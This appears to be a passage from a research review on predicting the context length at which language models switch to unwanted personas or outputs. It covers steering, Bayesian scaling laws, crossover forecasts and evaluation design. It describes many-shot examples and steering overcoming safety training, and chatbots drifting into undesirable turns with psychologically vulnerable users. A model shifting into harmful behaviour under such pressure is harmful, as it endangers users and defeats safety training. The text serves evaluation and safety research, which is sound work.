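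The formula also failed under strong steering. Llama's log-odds followed it for strengths between −3 and 3 on the dark-triad sets, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 on the nihilism sets. Beyond these limits, the probability drifted back toward 0.5, even in prompts with many examples. If stronger steering simply shifted the prior further, the probability would approach 0 or 1, so the Bayesian interpretation holds only for moderate strengths. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) cites several other studies in which strong steering degraded a model's performance.

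Even a moderate steering vector may not work equally well on all inputs. Tan and colleagues (2024) found that the same vector can have a weaker effect, no effect or the opposite effect on some inputs, as reported in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026). *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) proposes that prompting resembles steering with a different strength at each token. If so, steering with a constant strength can match a prompt's effect only on average.

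These failures are stronger evidence against the theory of steering than against the theory of context. When m = 0, the steering term vanishes, and b + γN^(1−α) could still describe the learning curve of a model that can't be steered.

Cases where extra examples make a model worse challenge the formula more directly, because it predicts that the log-odds never fall as long as every example fits the target. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested prompts with up to 16 examples. The first few brought most of the improvement for broadly defined targets, but further examples helped less and sometimes hurt when the target was narrowly defined, perhaps because the model picked up accidental features of their wording. Such errors are less likely with the yes-or-no persona questions.

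The formula also fits mixed evidence poorly. It depends only on how many examples favor each side, so their order should make no difference. But when Kossen and colleagues gave models equal numbers of ordinary and flipped labels, predictions leaned toward whichever labeling came last. Bigelow and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping every prompt consistent. To cover real conversations, the formula would need a term that gives recent text more weight.

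### Rival laws that fit equally well

An older Bayesian formula makes no use of a power-law discount. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, assume that a model averages over tasks, each of which gives the next example a fixed probability. With P₊ for the probability under the right task, P₋ for the probability under the others, and n for the number of examples, the log-odds of the right task are

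log-odds = ln(ρ₊/ρ₋) + K·n·ln(P₊/P₋)

Here ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the prior probabilities. The predicted probability of the next example moves from near P₋ to P₊ as the log-odds rise, so it can level off below 1, unlike in the persona formula.

The constant K allows for examples that are longer or more informative than others, and it shows how far a model is from exact Bayesian updating. Suppose P₊ is 0.95 and P₋ is 0.05. For independent examples, exact updating requires K = 1, so each example adds ln 19, or 2.9 nats, and the log-odds go from −2.2 to 2.2 in about one and a half examples. If that change takes 50 examples, K is only 0.03, and the model behaves as if it had seen one example for every 33 in the prompt. Gradual switches like those in the persona experiments therefore require an explanation of why each example has so little effect. Similar examples could be partly redundant, or the model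 might not use them fully.

Arora and colleagues compared their Bayesian law with two power laws and with a logistic curve in ln n. On small transformers trained on artificial sequences, all four had typical errors of 2.7% to 2.8% of the average probability, and the logistic curve did slightly better than the others. On seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the average errors were 16% to 17%, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The Bayesian law did best at extrapolating from the first few examples, but they tested this only on the artificial sequences.

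Arora and colleagues conclude that the models' behavior is compatible with a Bayesian reading, but say they have not proved it. Their fits suggest that safety training may work by lowering the prior for harmful behavior. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B had lower priors for such behavior than the base version, but enough examples still brought it out. In the persona formula, safety training would make b more negative. With α = 0.5, doubling b from −6 to −12 would move N* from 36 to 144 examples, which is still a short prompt for a modern model. But training may change more than the prior. In the small transformers, a method that trains on preferred and rejected outputs also changed the probabilities within each task, and all four laws then fitted less well.

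Copying can also produce the same curves. In the gradual copying model of graph tracing, the odds of a valid next word grow in proportion to N, so the log-odds grow as ln N. The term γN^(1−α) has nearly the same shape as a logarithm when α is near 1. Kowalyshyn and colleagues, who fitted the belief model to graph tracing, describe the persona work as evidence for both Bayesian updating and induction circuits. But the persona experiments didn't test for induction circuits, and a formula that fits the output can't identify the circuit that produced that output.

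### Whether the models perform Bayesian inference

More direct tests check properties that every Bayesian predictor must have. Suppose a model has read a series of coin flips and gives heads a probability of 60%. It then generates the next flip itself, adds that flip to the prompt and predicts again. If it gives heads 62% after generating heads and 57% after tails, the average is 0.6 × 62% + 0.4 × 57% = 60%, which matches the original prediction as required. If the figures were 65% and 60%, the average would be 63%, so the model would grow more confident in heads just from reading its own guesses. Statisticians call this requirement the martingale property, and it applies when the order of the observations carries no information.

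*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) found violations of this property in three experiments. The models' uncertainty also didn't shrink with more data as Bayesian learning requires. The paper concludes that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that result in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, but ask how much the violations worsen predictions. They measure the extra loss compared with an ideal Bayesian predictor, and separate the part that remains after averaging the predictions over all orders of the examples from the part that comes from using a single order. After 256 observations of a two-valued sequence, the extra loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and 0.011 bits for one with 14 billion. Both figures are for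 predictions mixed with a 50/50 guess given 1% weight. The predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ideal than to the plain frequencies in the prompt, especially after few observations.

The two papers are compatible, since a predictor can violate an exact rule and still predict almost as well. Neither settles the question for personas, because the ideal predictor in a coin-flip task is a known formula, while nobody knows what prior over personas a model ought to have after training on internet text. *Position* (2026), which argues for putting Bayesian methods into the software that coordinates AI agents, says more generally that a pretrained model often has no single clear Bayesian target. If researchers can choose the prior, the evidence strength and the discount to fit the curve, they can describe almost any smooth S-shaped curve as Bayesian.

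Another approach is to ask models to state their probabilities. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models an invented world with eight classes of protein, the exact probabilities of every measurement, and up to six experimental results. Models that answered without reasoning were far from the correct probabilities. With reasoning, recent open models came close, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could run code, came close even when no exact formula existed.

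These stated beliefs differ from the probability of "Yes" in the persona experiments. A model could apply Bayes' rule correctly in its written reasoning while its immediate answers followed some other rule. Without reasoning, recent models often picked the right protein but gave it too much or too little probability. Such errors change the height and steepness of a probability curve more than they change which hypothesis has the higher probability, so the crossover point N* may be easier to predict than the probabilities around it.

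*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a Bayesian model can be useful for a system that only roughly approximates Bayesian inference, partly because the system's deviations from it are informative. For the belief model, the most informative deviations are the low weight of each example and the influence of the order of the examples. Researchers can measure both without deciding whether the network represents a belief.

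## Forecasting a shift before it happens

Researchers use the word "prediction" for results of very different difficulty. With a formula for the context size at which a model switches, they can do four things, listed here from easiest to hardest:

1. Fit a curve they have already measured, by choosing the formula's constants to match it.
2. Interpolate, by fitting the formula under some conditions and predicting the results under others within the same range.
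3. Extrapolate to longer contexts, larger tasks or other models than those used for the fit.
4. Derive the crossover point from a description of the task and the model, before running any test.

Someone who deploys a model wants to know about a switch that nobody has seen yet, and this takes extrapolation or derivation.

### What the existing formulas have predicted

Park and colleagues describe their graph-tracing work as a framework for "predicting when discontinuous changes in behavior can be expected". So far, their power law in graph size is only a fit to transition points they had already measured. Forecasting with it would be risky. Between 25 and 144 words, a power law with an exponent of 1.25 is almost the same as n·log n, but at 2,500 words the power law puts the transition point about 29% later.

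The formula for the crossover point N* has been shown to interpolate, since the data that Bigelow and colleagues left out of the fit differed from the fitted data only in steering strength. They could test whether it also extrapolates, without new experiments, by fitting it only to the results for up to 16 examples and predicting the results for more than 16.

The model of competing strategies also interpolates, but over training time and the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues used it to calculate when a network would shift from generalizing to memorizing. The predicted times matched the observed ones well except for the last two shifts, apparently because the networks' move toward memorizing slowed late in training.

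The clearest extrapolation over context size comes from Arora and colleagues. On their artificial sequences, they fitted four laws to the first 5% of each learning curve and tested them on the remaining 95%. The errors below are relative to the average probability:

| Law | Error when fitted to the whole curve | Error when predicting from the first 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 2.8% | 4.9% |
| Power law | 2.7% | 6.2% |
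| Logistic curve in ln n | 2.7% | 8.1% |
| Power law that stays finite at zero examples | 2.7% | 11.4% |

Laws that fit equally well can therefore differ by more than a factor of two in forecasting. Extrapolation was also fairly easy in this task because the sequences came from five equally common sources. The right source started with log-odds of about −1.4, so the model had no strong default to overcome. When a persona starts at −6, much less change is visible in the first few examples.

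Researchers have derived from theory when a shift will happen only for idealized learners, such as an ideal student of the binary perceptron and a simplified model of linear attention. Neither theory gives a numerical prediction for a large language model.

### Three forecasts from the same two measurements

Suppose a researcher finds that a model gives a persona's answer a probability of 0.007 after 1 example and 0.047 after 9. The formula log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) has three constants, so two measurements leave one of them free. Each value of α, the exponent that discounts later examples, gives a different curve through both points:

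| Examples | α = 0.4 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| 9 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 36 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Crossover point N* | about 31 | 36 | about 55 |

A third measurement at 4 examples could in principle determine α, but the curves differ by only 0.003 there. The curves reach 90% after about 53, 67 and 135 examples.

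The range widens further if other laws are allowed. If every example counts equally (α = 0), the curve through the same two points crosses one half at 21 examples. If the log-odds grow as ln N, as they do with gradual copying, the curve crosses at 243.

Estimating these probabilities by counting sampled answers makes the problem worse. At 4 examples, a researcher would need about 9,000 answers to separate 0.017 from 0.020 by two standard errors. With 100 answers, they would expect about two from the persona in either case. At 16 examples, about 330 answers are enough to tell the two outer curves apart, so using prompts closer to the crossover helps more than measuring very short prompts more precisely.

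Reading the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly removes the sampling noise, because a single run gives the value 0.017 itself. Only the variation between prompts remains. If the log-odds have a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, averaging them over about 160 prompts separates the outer curves at 4 examples. Measuring the same prompt at every length also cancels some of this variation.

However, direct readings can be misleading at very low probabilities. If the model gives the persona's answer a 0.5% probability for an unrelated reason, such as misreading the question, most of the 0.7% measured after one example has nothing to do with the persona. An extrapolation from that measurement would start too high.

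### Calculating the switch from activations

Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, attempt something close to derivation. Their earlier formula gives the number of good tokens that a single attention head produces before a bad one. They now apply a version of it to whole models, with no constants to fit:

1. Write six phrases that express the desirable answer, such as "The Earth is round", and six that express the undesirable one, such as "The Earth is flat".
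2. Run the phrases through the model and average their vectors at the second-to-last layer, which gives one desirable and one undesirable vector.
3. Let the model add one token to the question, and average the vectors of the lengthened text.
4. If this average has at least as large a dot product with the undesirable vector as with the desirable one, predict an immediate undesirable answer. Otherwise, use the formula to calculate how much desirable output comes first.

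The method was tested on seven models with 124 million to 12 billion parameters, using three questions about a flat Earth, vaccines and hurting people. In 19 of 21 cases, it correctly predicted whether undesirable output would come immediately or later.

Johnson and Huo compare this score with a coin toss, which is too easy to beat when most cases are immediate. In a previous test on six of these models, they reported that always predicting "immediate" was right in 13 of 18 cases and the formula was right in 16. A method that is right 72% of the time would score at least 16 out of 18 about 9% of the time, so the formula's advantage could be luck. Six phrases are also a small sample, so for many model-question pairs the confidence interval for the quantity that decides between "immediate" and "later" included zero.

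The test also provides little evidence about when a delayed switch will happen, since it scored only whether the switch was immediate or delayed. Another test compared the predicted and actual steps in a single transformer layer with partly random weights. The formula predicted a switch at step 4, but 40 of 50 versions of the layer switched at step 5. The error may be larger in models with more layers. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) finds that the switch comes later as the number of layers grows in a simplified model that keeps only attention.

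Even a perfect version would need someone to write the phrases, so it could only warn of behavior that people had thought to look for.

### A fair test, and the closest attempt

To test a forecast fairly, researchers would publish it before anyone ran the long prompts. They would have to specify:

- the exact model, system prompt and examples, and the probability they will measure
- the short contexts they used for fitting, for example up to 16 examples
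- a predicted N* with an interval for each of several behaviors, including some that should not switch within the tested range
- the forecasts of rival laws and of a simple guess, such as the crossover point of the previous version of the model

An independent group would then run the long prompts and report every result. The group would score errors in N* as ratios, so that predicting 20 when the measured value is 40 counts as much as predicting 200 when it is 400.

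Among the researchers whose formulas appear above, only Johnson and Huo claim to have published a prediction before the data existed. They cite their April 2025 paper as the prediction and "Delusional Spirals", a collection of chat logs that Stanford researchers released in March 2026, as the data. Johnson and Huo analyzed 207,443 chatbot turns from 19 people who had reported psychological harm. The next turn was more likely to be undesirable if a larger share of the earlier content had been undesirable (odds ratio 4.7, where 1 means no association) or if the user's last message had been (2.7). Conversation length made almost no difference (1.04). Undesirable turns also tended to follow one another.

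These results are far from a fair test. The main text of the April 2025 paper by Johnson and Huo deals with tokens in a single response. It predicts that bad output continues once it has begun, and its formula implies that bad content in a prompt can make the switch happen earlier. But it makes no explicit prediction about user turns, or about the relative importance of length and the share of bad content. The later analysis used the Stanford researchers' labels for each message instead of activations, and did not calculate a turn at which a chatbot should switch.

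Johnson and Huo argue that no competing account predicts the same order of odds ratios. However, the size of an odds ratio depends on the unit its variable is measured in, so the order is weak evidence. Differences between conversations could also produce much of the pattern, because a conversation about a delusion is likely to have undesirable turns throughout.

### Warning signs that need no formula

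Ecologists have faced a similar problem. *Early warning signals* (2013), a review of their methods, explains that predicting a collapse used to require the right model, which people could build only after observing the collapse. Ecologists therefore looked for general signs, and one widely used since the work of Scheffer and colleagues in 2009 is critical slowing down, the slow recovery of a system near a transition. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) measures it by a rise in variance and in the correlation between successive values.

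Nobody seems to have looked for these signs as a prompt grows. The closest result concerns training. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) reports that, in a simplified model of how networks learn to reason, accuracy on single problems rises sharply and the variance in solution length peaks. A peak that accompanies the rise would help identify it afterwards, but might not give advance warning.

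Looking for the same signs in prompts would produce false alarms, because ordinary accumulation of evidence also raises variance and correlation. Suppose each example adds a fixed amount to the log-odds plus some independent noise, and no phase transition is coming. The variance of the log-odds between prompts still grows in proportion to the number of examples, N. The correlation between the log-odds after N examples and after N + 1 is √(N/(N + 1)), which rises from 0.71 after one example to 0.995 after a hundred.

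Measuring probabilities adds another false signal, because converting log-odds into probabilities makes the variation between prompts grow near the crossover even when the variation in log-odds stays constant. If the log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, the probabilities have a standard deviation of about 0.01 when the typical log-odds are −4, 0.05 at −2, and 0.12 at the crossover.

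Measuring recovery from a disturbance would be a better test. Researchers could insert one counterexample, continue with ordinary examples, and compare the log-odds with those for an undisturbed prompt. If all examples count equally, the counterexample lowers the log-odds by the same amount however many examples follow. If the model favors recent text, the difference fades at a steady rate. Neither explanation predicts that the difference will take longer to fade as the crossover approaches, so finding this would be evidence of critical slowing down.

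First-order transitions are harder to foresee. According to *Entropy Collapse* (2025), a paper with very sweeping claims, they show no critical slowing down at all. The two-valley system from the discussion of hysteresis, in which the old valley disappears at h = 0.385, shows when that is roughly true. The speed of recovery is the curvature of the valley that the system is in:

| Control parameter h | Speed of recovery in the old valley |
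|---|---|
| −0.385 | 3 |
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.385 | 0 |

At h = 0 the two valleys are equally deep. If random disturbances push the system into the other valley then, its recovery will have slowed by only a third. The slowing gives a clear warning only if the system stays in the old valley until that valley has almost disappeared.

The binary perceptron gives even less warning. Fifty examples before the crossover, the ideal learner's log-odds for the correct candidate are about −20, a probability of a few in a billion, and its error rate does not indicate the coming fall either.

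Early-warning signs have a mixed record in other fields. The 2013 review lists transitions that came without the usual signs, as well as false alarms. *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (2019) reports a negative result. Sevinchan, Roesch and Fan write in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) that the standard indicators tend to fail when data are scarce and the noise is correlated. They trained a network to estimate from example data how close a system is to a transition, and report good results on unfamiliar systems. Scarce data is less of a problem with language models because researchers can generate as many prompts as they like, but correlated noise is still a problem because every longer prompt contains the shorter ones.

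### Consequences for testing models

A model that behaves well in short contexts can still start behaving badly in long ones. Suppose the log-odds of an unwanted behavior are −20 + √N, where N is the number of examples in the context. After 128 examples, the behavior's probability is about 0.0002, so a test that samples one answer to each of 100 prompts would almost certainly miss it. At 400 examples, the probability reaches 50%.

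If each example takes 50 tokens, 400 examples fill 20,000 tokens, or 2% of the million-token context windows that several developers had introduced by 2025. On the same assumption, the persona experiments stopped at about 6,400 tokens, and the graph-tracing prompts with a change of graph ran to 3,000. Even the longest political texts in the study of opinion changes, at 80,000 tokens, would fill only 8%. Most research on context thresholds has therefore covered a small part of the range that users can reach.

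Evaluators need long prompts whose contents support the unwanted behavior. Adding irrelevant text to a test prompt is not enough. In the Stanford chats, the length of a conversation predicted almost nothing once its content was taken into account.

Forecasters also need to repeat the test when the system changes. Steering moves the crossover. A system prompt should do the same if it also only shifts the log-odds, but Bigelow and colleagues didn't test this. They ran their models in a compressed 4-bit format, so the uncompressed versions may switch at different points. Model size matters too, as the faster switch of the 70-billion-parameter Llama showed.

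Further training can move the threshold abruptly. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned small transformers on one of the five sources. The fitted prior suddenly concentrated on that source after a certain amount of fine-tuning, and larger models needed more of it. A small update could therefore leave a threshold almost unchanged or move it a long way.

Tests should include context sizes on both sides of the expected crossover. The three curves above all reach 10% after 14 to 16 examples, but they reach 90% anywhere from 53 to 135. A suitable test would start below 14 examples, continue past 135, and measure at many points between. If the behavior hasn't appeared by the largest size, evaluators should report that size, the log-odds at that size, and how fast they are rising. Two models can both give an unwanted answer a probability of 0.0002 after 128 examples, even though its log-odds are flat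 in one model and rising steadily in the other.
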